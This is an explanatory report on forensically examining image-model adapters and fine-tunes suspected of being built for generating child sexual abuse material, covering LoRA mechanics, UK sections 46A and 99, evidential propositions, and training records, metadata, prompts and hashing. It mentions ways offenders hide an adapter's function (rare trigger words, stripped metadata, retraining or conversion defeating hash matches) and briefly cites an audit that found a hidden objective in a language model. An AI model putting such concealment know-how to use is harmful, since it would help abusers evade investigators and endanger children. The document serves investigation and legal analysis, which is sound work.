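# Forensic evidence that a generative model was built or tuned for a prohibited purpose

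## Generative models, adapters and how they are examined

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, video, sound or text. Its output depends mostly on its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output resembles a collection of examples. Some laws now punish people who make or possess a model designed to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so police, prosecutors and defence experts may have to argue about what a model was designed to do.

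A typical case could begin with a small file on a seized computer, with a meaningless filename and no description. The format shows that it is an adapter, a set of weight changes that a user loads on top of a larger image model to specialise it. The adapter may make that model better at drawing herons, or it may make it produce CSAM. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that trying to generate CSAM is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the motive and whether or not the attempt succeeds. An investigator there therefore cannot test the adapter by loading it and prompting for images, and has to judge the file without seeing its output.

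A model's purpose is the use for which a person made or adapted it, so it is a fact about the person. The numbers in the model file are more direct evidence of specialisation, a shift towards a kind of output caused by training on data of that kind. Capability is broader and covers whatever a model can produce under some input, whether or not anyone intended it. A general-purpose model, made for a wide range of uses, can have an unlawful capability that nobody deliberately trained into it, because such models combine concepts they learned separately. Evidence that a model can produce something is therefore not enough to show that anyone made it to do so.

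### Weights, base models and fine-tunes

The weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, across the network's many layers. The image models in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments have between 860 million and 12 billion weights. An examiner who opens such a file finds no pictures or list of topics, and cannot tell what any single weight means by looking at it.

Most people who make an image model start from a base model that someone else has published, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, and train it further on a smaller set of chosen pictures. The result is called a fine-tune. In a full fine-tune, every weight may change. If the base model's weights are Φ₀, the new model's weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. The new file is therefore as large as the old one, and the effects of the new training are mixed in with everything the base model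 had already learned.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion and FLUX are diffusion models. Their training runs backwards from what a user wants: the software takes a picture and mixes random noise into it, a little at first and then more, until only noise is left. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, give the standard formula for the mixture at step t, which in slightly simplified notation is

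x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the picture, ε is the noise, and a_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the steps. The network receives the mixture x_t and estimates ε. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a set of small denoising problems that together teach the model to turn noise back into data.

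*Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that the software starts a new image from pure noise. A neural network estimates the noise, the software removes some of that estimated noise, and the process repeats on the slightly cleaner result. To make the image follow a written prompt, the network makes two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image and decodes it into a viewable picture only at the end. This is of legal interest because an examiner can run the denoising steps, record the network's internal activity and stop before any picture exists, as Suriyakumar and colleagues do.

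### Adapters and merged checkpoints

Full fine-tuning is costly for large models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method for language models, low-rank adaptation, and people who customise image models have since taken it up. The method freezes the base weights. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, it trains two thin matrices instead: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the software can add it on:

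W' = W + BA

The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant, which doesn't change the idea.) Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. A full fine-tune can change a million numbers independently. At rank 32, B and A hold 64,000 numbers in total, 32,000 each. Their product can still alter every one of the million cells, but each column of BA has to be a blend of the same 32 columns. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs few independent directions of change. For the language model GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288.

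B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base. Whatever BA contains at the end therefore came from the later training. This makes an adapter easier to examine than a full fine-tune, because it stores the change separately, while with a full fine-tune the examiner has to subtract the base model's weights to find it.

An adapter file is also very small. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yuan and colleagues put a rank-32 adapter at about 25 MB and the whole model at around 5 GB, about 200 times as large. The adapter is small partly because of its low rank and partly because, in practice, these adapters change only the model's attention layers, where the prompt influences the image and parts of the image influence one another. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file from 350 GB to 35 MB.

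A 25 MB adapter can't produce anything without a base model, so an examiner who wants to know what the adapter does needs the base model too. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore treat capability as depending on the base model and on how people use the two together, which can include loading several adapters at once. They narrow the problem to whether someone trained the adapter directly on data from the prohibited category, which has a definite answer. This question concerns specialisation and leaves out harmful capability that arises only when someone combines files.

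A user can also add BA to W once, save the result, W', and discard B and A. This produces a merged checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights). It behaves like the base model with the adapter loaded, but it is as large as the base model and contains no separate adapter to examine. An examiner can recover BA by subtracting W from W', but this requires the exact base model.

Yuan and colleagues found that adapter descriptions on the public sites where hobbyists exchange them were often incomplete, inconsistent or misleading. Uploaders may also leave out the trigger words, which are the words in a prompt that call up what the adapter has learned. An unlabelled adapter is not suspicious in itself. CivitAI, one of the largest of these sites, reports that its users trained hundreds of thousands of new adapters in one month.

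### Why the tool became a target

Laws against CSAM have traditionally dealt with images, but a single adapter file can produce any number of new images, and deleting those images does not remove the file. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, explains the problem in *Harm without limits* (2026). Adapters are small enough to share easily and they run offline, so closing the page that hosted one does little once someone has downloaded a copy. On one dark web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 separate custom models, including some that reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims.

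In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the IWF counted 6,310 images, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The same article reports that the UK has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate such material.

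According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images that the organisation acted on in 2025 were AI-generated, or about 1 percent. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, received more than 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI that year. However, 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that anyone could act on, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Just over 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. These figures all count images, videos or reports rather than models. The figure of 202 models comes from a single forum, and the IWF judges that the true number is probably much higher than monitoring can show, because people also keep models on offline devices and share them over encrypted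 networks.

### Holding the weights, or only asking questions

The methods an examiner can use depend first on their access to the model. With white-box access, the examiner has the weights and can compare the file with other files, measure the changes that training made and observe the network's internal activity. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs to a system that someone else runs and study the outputs.

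When police seize an offender's computer, the model's weights tend to be on it. The IWF reports that offenders prefer open models, which they can download and run on their own machines without moderation. Some of their forums warn against cloud services, or ban members who use them, for fear that the company will keep records. An online service keeps its weights on the company's servers, so an outside investigator can only query the model unless the company cooperates or a court compels it to.

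A seized adapter still falls short of white-box access as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it. That definition covers the training data, settings and software pipeline as well as the weights, and its main example is a developer investigating its own system. Police may have the weights but none of the training history. They may also have no lawful way to look at the output, which rules out the simplest test of the adapter.

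Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box access, but the term has no settled meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it to mean access to the records around a deployed model, such as logs and prompts, but not to the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. An expert who uses the term in a statement should specify which meaning they intend.

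As the latter paper explains, the space of possible inputs is too large to cover by sampling, so the result of querying a model depends on how skilfully the tester chooses the inputs. A tester who finds nothing may have chosen the wrong ones. It is less clear how much access to the weights helps. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, and a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team also had the data, the exercise does not isolate the effect of having the weights. The same paper cites a comparison of methods for detecting deception, in which those that used the model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its output. Both results come from language models and may not apply to image adapters.

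### Measuring how often a test is wrong

Whatever access an examiner has to a model, most technical tests produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as a finding. To see what the usual error figures mean, suppose a test scores adapters from 0 to 100 for signs of training on photographs of birds. An examiner tries it on nine adapters of known origin. The four bird adapters score 90, 80, 60 and 40. The five others score 70, 50, 30, 20 and 10.

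The true positive rate is the share of bird adapters that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of the other adapters that it wrongly flags. Both depend on where the examiner puts the threshold:

| Flag every score above | Bird adapters flagged | Others flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 55 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
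| 35 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single figure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bird adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen adapter of another kind. Four bird adapters and five others make 20 pairs. The bird adapter scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

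An AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it does not measure how often a test wrongly flags innocent adapters. The test in the example has an AUROC of 0.85 whether the examiner's threshold flags none of the innocent adapters or two in five. When a court weighs an accusation, the false positive rate at the threshold the examiner used matters more, as does the number of innocent adapters used to estimate that rate. With only five, one more or one fewer false positive changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

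A test's measured false positive rate also depends on which innocent adapters it is tried on. A method for detecting bird adapters that has been tested only on adapters for cars and castles may appear accurate but wrongly flag adapters for bats. For CSAM, the difficult comparison is with adapters trained on lawful adult pornography. A low false positive rate on landscape and portrait adapters is little guide to the rate on these.

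## What the law requires to be proved

A forensic test is useful to a court only if it bears on something the prosecution has to prove. For a model on a seized computer in England or Wales, the most direct offence is in section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, inserted by section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 46A covers the tool rather than the images. Parliament passed similar provisions for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

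### Making, adapting or possessing a "thing"

Under section 46A it is an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images, or in facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use, known in the statute as a "CSA image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, managers who consented to or connived at it are also guilty.

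A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Adapters, full fine-tunes and merged checkpoints are all information in electronic form. Because the wording includes "facilitating", an adapter need only help a base model to produce the images. The wording also seems broad enough to cover a saved configuration that loads several adapters together.

CSA images are either indecent photographs or "pseudo-photographs" of a child, or "prohibited images", which include drawn or cartoon-style depictions of abuse. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. The English offence can cover an adapter that produces only drawings. The Scottish version, which ministers added by amending the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would not, because it covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs.

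The words "for use" are difficult to interpret, but they rule out a case based on capability alone. A developer who builds a general-purpose model for illustrators has not made it for creating CSA images, even if some users create such images with it. Several peers wanted the law to go further for that reason. Section 46A has no qualifier such as "primarily" or "only", and no rule for deciding what a thing is for. A court could look for the maker's actual aim, or it could judge the file from its features and the circumstances around it.

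The government has described the offence's target more narrowly than section 46A does. Its factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to make CSAM. Neither "optimise" nor "specifically" appears in the section. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) also give optimised models as the main example, but add "wider technologies that can be used to create this content", such as CGI programs. Read literally, that phrase sets a capability test that would cover ordinary 3D software, which is hard to reconcile with the section's words "made or adapted for use". The notes are also weak authority, because they describe an earlier draft and Parliament has not endorsed them.

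In a possession case, the prosecution may have to prove the purpose of someone other than the accused. Suppose a man buys an adapter from an anonymous seller on a forum. The prosecution has to prove that he possessed the file and that somebody made or adapted it for creating CSA images, but not that he took any part in making it. Messages that show his sexual interest in children are weak evidence of why the seller trained the file. A message describing what the seller had advertised would be much stronger evidence. The prosecution therefore relies more on the file itself than it would if the accused were the maker, whose own computer may hold the training pictures and notes.

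### What the accused must prove

Anyone charged with possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator has a defence if they prove both that they did not know what it was and that they had no cause to suspect it. Someone who honestly believed that an adapter was harmless does not have this defence if its name, price or source gave them cause for suspicion. A second defence, available only for possession, covers a person who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

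A person charged with making or adapting a generator cannot use either defence, but the prosecution must prove that they made or adapted it for the prohibited use. Someone who trained an adapter on a folder of pictures without knowing what was in it would deny that purpose, and would not need a special defence.

Section 46B adds defences for the security services, for Ofcom (the UK communications regulator) when it carries out its online safety functions, and for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for the purposes of criminal proceedings. Forensic experts on both sides may need the last of these, because an expert who copies a seized generator onto a laboratory computer possesses it. There is no general defence for academic research, though the Act separately lets ministers authorise organisations to test models.

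All these defences use the words "to prove". The Home Office explains that similar defences to a related offence, which concerns instruction manuals, place the legal burden on the accused, who must prove the defence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. That is the natural reading here too, but it is not certain, because English courts have sometimes interpreted such wording as requiring the accused only to raise enough evidence for the prosecution to answer.

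A separate exemption protects internet companies that store files for users. A provider does not commit the offence if it did not know that a file was a generator when the user uploaded it, and if it promptly removed the file or disabled access on finding out. Cause to suspect does not remove a sharing site's protection, though it would defeat the "no knowledge" defence of an individual who downloaded an adapter from that site. Once someone sends the site convincing evidence about a particular adapter, the site must promptly remove it or disable access to stay protected. The exemption covers only information that users provide, so a company that built its own image-generating service for the prohibited use could not rely on it.

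### Whether section 72 is in force

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, as the law firm DWF explained in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 72 was still not in force in late August 2026, when the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marked it as "prospective". The Secretary of State sets its starting date by regulations, so anyone who wants to rely on the section needs to check for later commencement regulations.

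The date when someone trained an adapter may affect what a prosecutor can charge. A person who trained it before the section comes into force has not committed the new offence by training it. But possession continues over time, so a person who still has the file when the section comes into force can be guilty of possessing it from then on.

Despite the gap, making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM were already crimes in the UK, and a model found with such images can be evidence of how the accused made them.

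### The redraft of March 2026

The earlier draft instead made it a crime to "make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a CSA image-generator", and defined a generator as anything made or adapted for use in creating CSA images. The word "adapt" did not cover the most common case, fine-tuning an ordinary image model, because the base model was not a CSA image-generator to begin with. The draft therefore added a rule that making a generator included adapting something else "in such a way that it becomes" one.

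On 2 March 2026 the House of Lords agreed to the present wording, set out in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). The new wording separates the person who makes or adapts a thing from the person who possesses or supplies one, and it drops the rule about what the thing "becomes". It also states that a thing can be a service. In Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, welcomed that addition because much modern AI runs in the cloud rather than on a user's hard drive.

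In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote that the changes made the scope clear for each kind of conduct, and Lord Hanson told the Lords that the policy was the same. The new wording could still help the prosecution when a model does not work. Under the old wording, a defendant could have argued that a botched fine-tune never "became" a generator. The test is now what the person made or adapted the model for. However, a court that accepts the ministers' account may decide that the old wording meant the same.

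### Section 99 and the reasonable person

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, deals with "nudification" tools, which make fake but realistic intimate images of a person. It is structured much like section 72, but it expressly states the test for purpose. A person makes or supplies a thing for use as a generator of such images if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so.

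| | Section 72: CSA images | Section 99: purported intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Offence | No offence |
| How to decide what the thing is for | No stated rule | What a reasonable person would think |
| "No knowledge or cause to suspect" defence | Yes, but not for making or adapting | No |
| "All reasonable steps" defence | No | Yes |
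| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Still prospective in late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

Under section 99, an investigator can build much of a case from material outside the weights, such as the tool's name, its advertisements and the examples on its website. Hanson and Levitt state that the offence covers these tools whether or not users have the consent of the person shown, so a maker gains little from having privately hoped that customers would use the tool only with consent. Consent is relevant to the defence, which requires the maker or supplier to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without consent. Records of filters, blocked requests and complaints would be relevant to that defence. In October 2026 the Home Office published guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*.

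A defendant can argue that section 72 requires proof of what the maker actually intended, because Parliament wrote a reasonable-person test into section 99 and left it out of section 72. A prosecutor can answer that section 72 punishes possession by people who never met the maker, so it must be possible to infer a file's purpose from the file and its surroundings. The prosecutor seems right about the evidence, but that doesn't settle the legal test, because courts routinely infer actual intentions from circumstances.

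### How other laws define the purpose

Texas has a much narrower rule. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing CSAM or certain unlawful deepfakes. The state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. The European Parliament took a position between the Texan and British ones in June 2025, when it voted for a revised EU directive on child sexual abuse to cover AI systems designed or adapted "primarily" for such crimes. The vote set Parliament's negotiating position but did not create an offence.

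The choice of adverb can change the outcome of a case. A man might train an adapter on a large collection of lawful adult pornography and a smaller collection of abuse images because he wants to produce both kinds. The Texas rule would probably not apply to the adapter, because producing CSAM was not his sole intent. Whether he designed it "primarily" for CSAM is arguable, and the proportions of the training data would be important evidence. Under section 46A, one prohibited use among several appears to be enough. An estimate of the share of abuse images in the training data could therefore matter much more under one law than under another.

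The main US federal offences cover producing, distributing, receiving or possessing visual depictions, or attempting to do so. In a federal case, a specialised adapter would mainly be evidence of how the accused made the images or what images the accused was trying to make.

### Older laws on dual-use objects

Courts had to determine the purpose of objects long before generative models existed. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court considered the case of an Iowa shop that sold pipes, scales and powders for diluting drugs. Federal law banned the sale of drug paraphernalia, which it defined as items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court held that "primarily intended" referred to an item's likely use, judged objectively, and not to the seller's private intentions. It judged an item with several uses by how customers in general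 were likely to use it, rather than by what one customer did. The statute listed evidence a court could consider, including instructions, advertising, how the shop displayed the item, and whether it had lawful uses.

But the Court also required prosecutors to prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the items with drugs. An adapter raises the same two issues. Its description, trigger words and sample images can show what it is likely to be for, but the accused's knowledge needs separate evidence. Under section 46A, knowledge arises mostly through the defences, where the burden of proof is on the accused rather than the prosecution.

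Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 deals with hacking tools, many of which security professionals also use. The prosecution must prove what the defendant intended or believed. It is an offence to make or adapt an article intending it for use in a computer crime, to supply one believing that such use is likely, or to obtain one intending to use it to commit such a crime. Crown Prosecution Service guidance directs prosecutors to consider whether the article is widely available through legitimate channels and commonly used for lawful purposes.

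Under section 3A, a criminal hacker can be convicted over a program while a penetration tester with an identical copy is not, because the offence depends on what each of them intended. Section 46A treats people who make a model similarly. For people who possess one, liability depends instead on why someone made it, and section 46A has no equivalent of the section 3A offence of obtaining an innocent tool for criminal use.

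### Four propositions

An expert's report on a suspect model may contain claims of four different kinds:

1. **Descent:** the file descends from model X.
2. **Training data:** the file was trained on data Y.
3. **Specialisation:** the file is specialised towards output Z.
4. **Purpose:** a person made or adapted the file for producing Z.

Only the claim about purpose matches the words of section 46A. The other claims are evidence of purpose, and it is easy to mistake one claim for another.

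Proving which base model a seized model came from does not prove what data it was later trained on. A comparison of weights might show that the model started from Stable Diffusion, but so did a vast number of fine-tunes for landscapes, logos and cartoon characters. It would be far more incriminating if someone had already tuned the base model for CSAM, though that still would not show what the later training added. The new maker might even have been trying to remove the unlawful capability.

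The presence of certain images in a model's training data does not establish that the model specialises in producing them. A base model trained on billions of pictures from the web may have taken in some abuse images without becoming noticeably more likely to produce them. On a smaller scale, a hobbyist might train an adapter on a large collection of castle pictures with a few bird photographs added, or stop training after a few minutes, and end up with an adapter that draws birds no better than the base model.

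Specialisation does not establish purpose. A person may train an adapter on a bulk download without looking through it, and the adapter will shift towards whatever was in it. A police laboratory may build a specialised model to test a detection method, as section 46B allows. Specialisation can also be broader than intended, for example when an adapter for one artist's portraits changes the style of every picture made with it.

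The reverse inferences also fail. A person can aim to make a generator and end up with a file that has no measurable specialisation. Someone can specialise a model without any new training by merging it with an adapter that another person trained. An examiner can sometimes identify part of the training data without knowing which base model the file came from.

If an examiner can prove that somebody trained an adapter on a carefully selected and captioned collection of abuse images, few innocent explanations are left. That inference is strong because a person selected and captioned the images. The claim about purpose also depends on who that person was, which can't be determined from the weights. A file can be a generator of abuse images beyond doubt and still contain no evidence that the computer's owner made it.

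An example in the government's factsheet shows that a model's specialisation does not establish its purpose. The factsheet describes offenders who optimise a model by training it on "the likeness of a specific child". Ordinary, lawful family photographs would be enough for that. A parent who wants illustrations for a birthday book could train an adapter on the same photographs with the same settings. Both adapters would be specialised towards the child's face, and the two files could be practically identical. If the offender trained his adapter to produce abuse images, he made it for the prohibited use, but no examination of the weights alone could distinguish it from the parent's.

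### Hard cases

**A lawful adapter that someone later misuses.** A costume designer trains an adapter on pictures of historical clothing and publishes it. A stranger downloads it and uses it in making CSAM. His crime doesn't change the purpose for which she made it. He has committed an offence by making the images, but a charge of possessing a CSA image-generator is much harder to prove, because nobody made or adapted this file for creating such images. He obtained a file made for a lawful purpose and misused it. Section 3A would cover that conduct for a hacking tool, but section 46A does not cover it for an image-generator. If he trained the adapter further for the new use, section 46A would cover both adapting and possessing it. The examiner's most useful finding might then be a difference between the seized file and the published original.

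Section 46A can apply even if no prohibited data was used in training. A person who merges two lawful adapters into a new checkpoint in order to create CSA images has made a thing for that use, and examining the adapters separately would miss this. If the person only loads both adapters into ordinary software for one session and saves nothing, it is less clear what "thing" they have made. A prosecutor could argue that the software, set up in that way, is an adapted program. The defence could reply that choosing two files from a menu is using a program rather than adapting it. Any resulting images would support a simpler charge.

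A man collects abuse images and trains an adapter on them, but he chooses bad settings and the adapter produces only coloured noise. Tests of its output would find nothing, and tests of its weights might find no recognisable specialisation. He may still be guilty on the wording of section 46A, because he made the adapter for the prohibited use and the section does not require it to work. The defence would argue that a file which cannot help anyone create an image is not "for use" in creating one. The prosecution could instead charge an attempt, since English law punishes attempts even when the facts make the full offence impossible. On either charge, the training folder and the software's records would matter more than the weights, and a negative result from a model test would not clear him.

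If a woman downloads an adapter labelled "watercolour landscapes" that somebody made to produce CSAM, she possesses a CSA image-generator despite the label. She would need to prove that she neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was made for. It would help her if the file had an ordinary source and a plausible description, and if there were no sign that she ever loaded it. The label would help her very little if she found the file on an abuse forum or typed its hidden trigger words into her software. The defence for people who received a generator unasked doesn't fit her case well, because she requested the download, although she could argue that she never requested a generator.

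A file can also be falsely labelled as a CSAM generator. For example, a fraudster might sell a landscape adapter to a buyer who believes that it produces CSAM. The buyer does not possess a generator, because nobody made the file for that use. He may still be guilty of attempting to possess one, and the evidence would be the advertisement, the payment and his messages to the seller.

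## Training records, file metadata and the maker's own words

An adapter's weights can show where it came from and how training changed it, but the maker's reasons for training it are easier to find in their files and messages. Someone who sorts pictures into a folder, captions them and promises a customer a particular kind of file leaves a record of those choices, often with dates and an account name. Police have collected folders, messages and bank records for decades, and a jury can understand them without any mathematics. Each kind of record supports some of the four propositions (descent, training data, specialisation and purpose) better than others, and each can mislead.

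### Training folders, captions and logs

A hobbyist who trains an adapter at home usually starts with a folder of pictures, often with a short text caption describing each one. A configuration file lists the folder, the base model and the settings, and the training software writes a log as it runs.

The folder is the best evidence of training data, and a careful selection of pictures is also strong evidence of purpose. But finding a folder beside an adapter does not prove that the training software read it. The user may have collected the pictures for a later attempt, or added some and deleted others after training. The configuration file and the log can link the folder to the adapter if they name the same folder and give the same number of images.

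Captions that the user typed show that he looked at the pictures and indicate what he wanted the model to learn. However, captioning software can write thousands of captions without anyone opening a picture. An examiner has to find out how the captions were written before using them to argue that the accused knew what was in the folder.

A configuration file supports claims about descent and training data, but it only describes a planned run, which may have crashed or never started if the file is an example that came with the software. A log of a completed run is better evidence. However, anyone can edit a log, and a user who rented a computer online may have left the log there. Neither a configuration file nor a log establishes specialisation, because a completed run can still produce a useless adapter. Many training programs can also generate sample pictures at intervals, which show what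 the adapter had learned by then. A user who looked at these pictures and let the training continue would find it hard to claim that he didn't expect the result.

The training pictures may be lawful. Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, described the trade in these adapters in a technical note that the Council of the EU circulated to national delegations in March. Makers train on known series of abuse images, but also on social media pictures of child celebrities and photographs of children they know. If the training photographs are lawful, investigators need captions, prompts or messages to show the adapter's purpose.

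### Metadata inside the adapter file

Some training software copies part of these records into a block of text in the adapter file, called a header. The header stays in the file when someone copies it, so it may be the only training record left when police find an adapter somewhere other than the computer that made it.

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much these headers contain. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, they collected the descriptions and file metadata of 63,288 image adapters from a large public hosting platform. About 21 percent came from a program that writes a detailed header, with training settings, dataset information, and how often captions and trigger words appeared in training. Another 45 percent came from a program that records only the base model, the length of the training and a single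 trigger word. The rest came from a mixture of software.

A detailed header supports claims about an adapter's descent and training data, and a folder name or trigger word may suggest its purpose. But the text isn't bound to the weights, so anyone can rewrite or delete it without changing how the adapter behaves. Africa and colleagues found that descriptions were often incomplete, and warn that an uploader with something to hide controls what the descriptions say.

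Some entries can be checked against the weights. Africa and colleagues could read the rank of 91.5 percent of the adapters from their weight files, and for 92.4 percent they could read which parts of the network the adapter changes. If a header lists the rank as 32 but the matrices have rank 16, somebody has edited the header, moved it from another file or resized the adapter after training. The name of the base model is harder to check this way, because many models have matrices of the same shape.

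Missing training metadata is weak evidence of concealment. The survey covered adapters from an ordinary public site, and fewer than a quarter of them had rich training metadata. Some makers do remove it, since Europol reports that members of abuse forums exchange advice on cleaning metadata.

Unusual training choices are also poor grounds for suspicion. Africa and colleagues searched the 13,224 adapters with detailed headers for techniques that can hide what an adapter does from anyone who doesn't know its trigger word. Rare trigger words appeared in 12.4 percent, but hobbyists commonly use one to teach a model a particular person or pet. Only 22 adapters, or 0.2 percent, combined a rare trigger word with a second technique that can help hide a function, and that technique also has innocent uses. The low figure doesn't show that concealment is rare, because a maker who wants to hide an adapter's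 function has good reason to delete the header. Because of these gaps, the same researchers built a detector that examines the weights instead.

### Titles, forum posts and messages

According to Europol, people who make abuse models usually start in ordinary online communities for image-generation hobbyists and later discuss their models on the dark web. One dark web board devoted entirely to AI-generated CSAM had more than 165,000 registered accounts in March 2026, though some people may hold several. Members post tutorials, ask for help and share adapters, which more skilled members improve and share again. A seized adapter may therefore have had several makers, and a post by the first is only indirect evidence of the last one's intent.

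A title or description can be direct evidence of purpose if the maker wrote it. An INTERPOL group found that dark web users had mentioned hundreds of adapters and models, some with titles that name a sexual act or a childlike body. Other titles name only a visual style or a small detail and would look harmless on a seized computer. The person who posted a file may not have made it, and a seller may exaggerate or lie about what it does.

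Requests can explain why a maker trained a particular model. IWF's *The horror and the heartbreak* (2024) describes a forum user who asked whether anyone had yet trained an adapter on a known abuse victim, whom the charity calls Olivia. Its analysts found such a model, free to download. Another user had shared a page of links to models of 128 named victims. If a maker answers such a request with a file, the exchange is strong evidence of purpose and some evidence of training data. He may still have trained the model earlier for himself, or sent a different file under that name, so the examiner needs to match the file he sent to the file in evidence.

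People tend to be franker in private messages, but they also boast. In an Alaska case described by the US Justice Department, a man reported an airman to the police and handed over their text messages. Because of those messages, investigators searched the informant's own phone and found a claim that he could make virtual-reality CSAM from pictures of real children. The claim is good evidence of what he was willing to do but much weaker evidence that he had a working tool, and it does not identify a file.

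### Prompts and payments

Image software often saves the prompt and settings inside each picture it makes, and some programs also keep a separate history. A prompt saved with its picture shows what the model can produce, while a long series of prompts is evidence of what the user wanted. If the user had trained the adapter shortly before, the prompts are also evidence of why he trained it, but they prove much less about an adapter that someone else made.

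Prompt records can also test a claim that images were generated by accident. A Utah man charged in August 2026 told police that AI images of children had arisen "by accident multiple times", according to KSL's *AI technology worker in Utah faces 10 felonies*. The charges are unproven. In a case like his, the claim would be more credible if the prompts described adults rather than children.

The prompt embedded in a picture comes from whoever generated it, who may not be the person who stored it. Rackham (2025), in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, an account from Greater Manchester Police, explains that investigators do not always have the original image, so the attached data may not be what they need. The data is more useful when they recover the original from the suspect's device.

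Payment records are most useful for identifying people. Greater Manchester Police traced Hugh Nelson, who sold abuse images under an online name, through the money his customers sent him. A series of payments can also show that someone ran a business and when it operated. But bank records seldom show what a customer bought, and Nelson's customers were paying for images rather than an adapter. A prosecutor who wants to use a payment as evidence of why someone made an adapter needs an advertisement or message that connects the money to it.

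### Preserving the file

Before analysing a suspect model, an examiner needs a way to prove later that nobody has altered it. The usual method is a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, always 64 with the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and in practice two different files never share one. The examiner hashes the model at seizure, works on a copy, and can hash the copy before trial to show that it still matches.

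A hash can reveal changes to a file only if they were made after the hash was calculated. In the Utah case, KSL reports that the accused's former wife found the images and gave the FBI cloud storage folders, a computer, a hard drive and a thumb drive. A hash from the FBI's laboratory could not rule out changes made before she handed them over. To rule those out, investigators would need the storage company's records of when each file arrived and from which account.

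A matching hash also shows that a seized adapter is an exact copy of a known one, so police can search for known adapters much as they search for known images. The method fails if the file has changed at all. Editing one word of the header changes the hash, even though the weights stay the same. So does saving the weights in another format or with fewer decimal places, even though the adapter will produce almost the same pictures. Merging the adapter into a base model or training it for one more step also changes the hash. An examiner can get around edited headers by hashing the weights separately, but conversion and retraining still defeat the comparison. Two files with different hashes may therefore be closely related, and only comparing their weights can settle whether they are.

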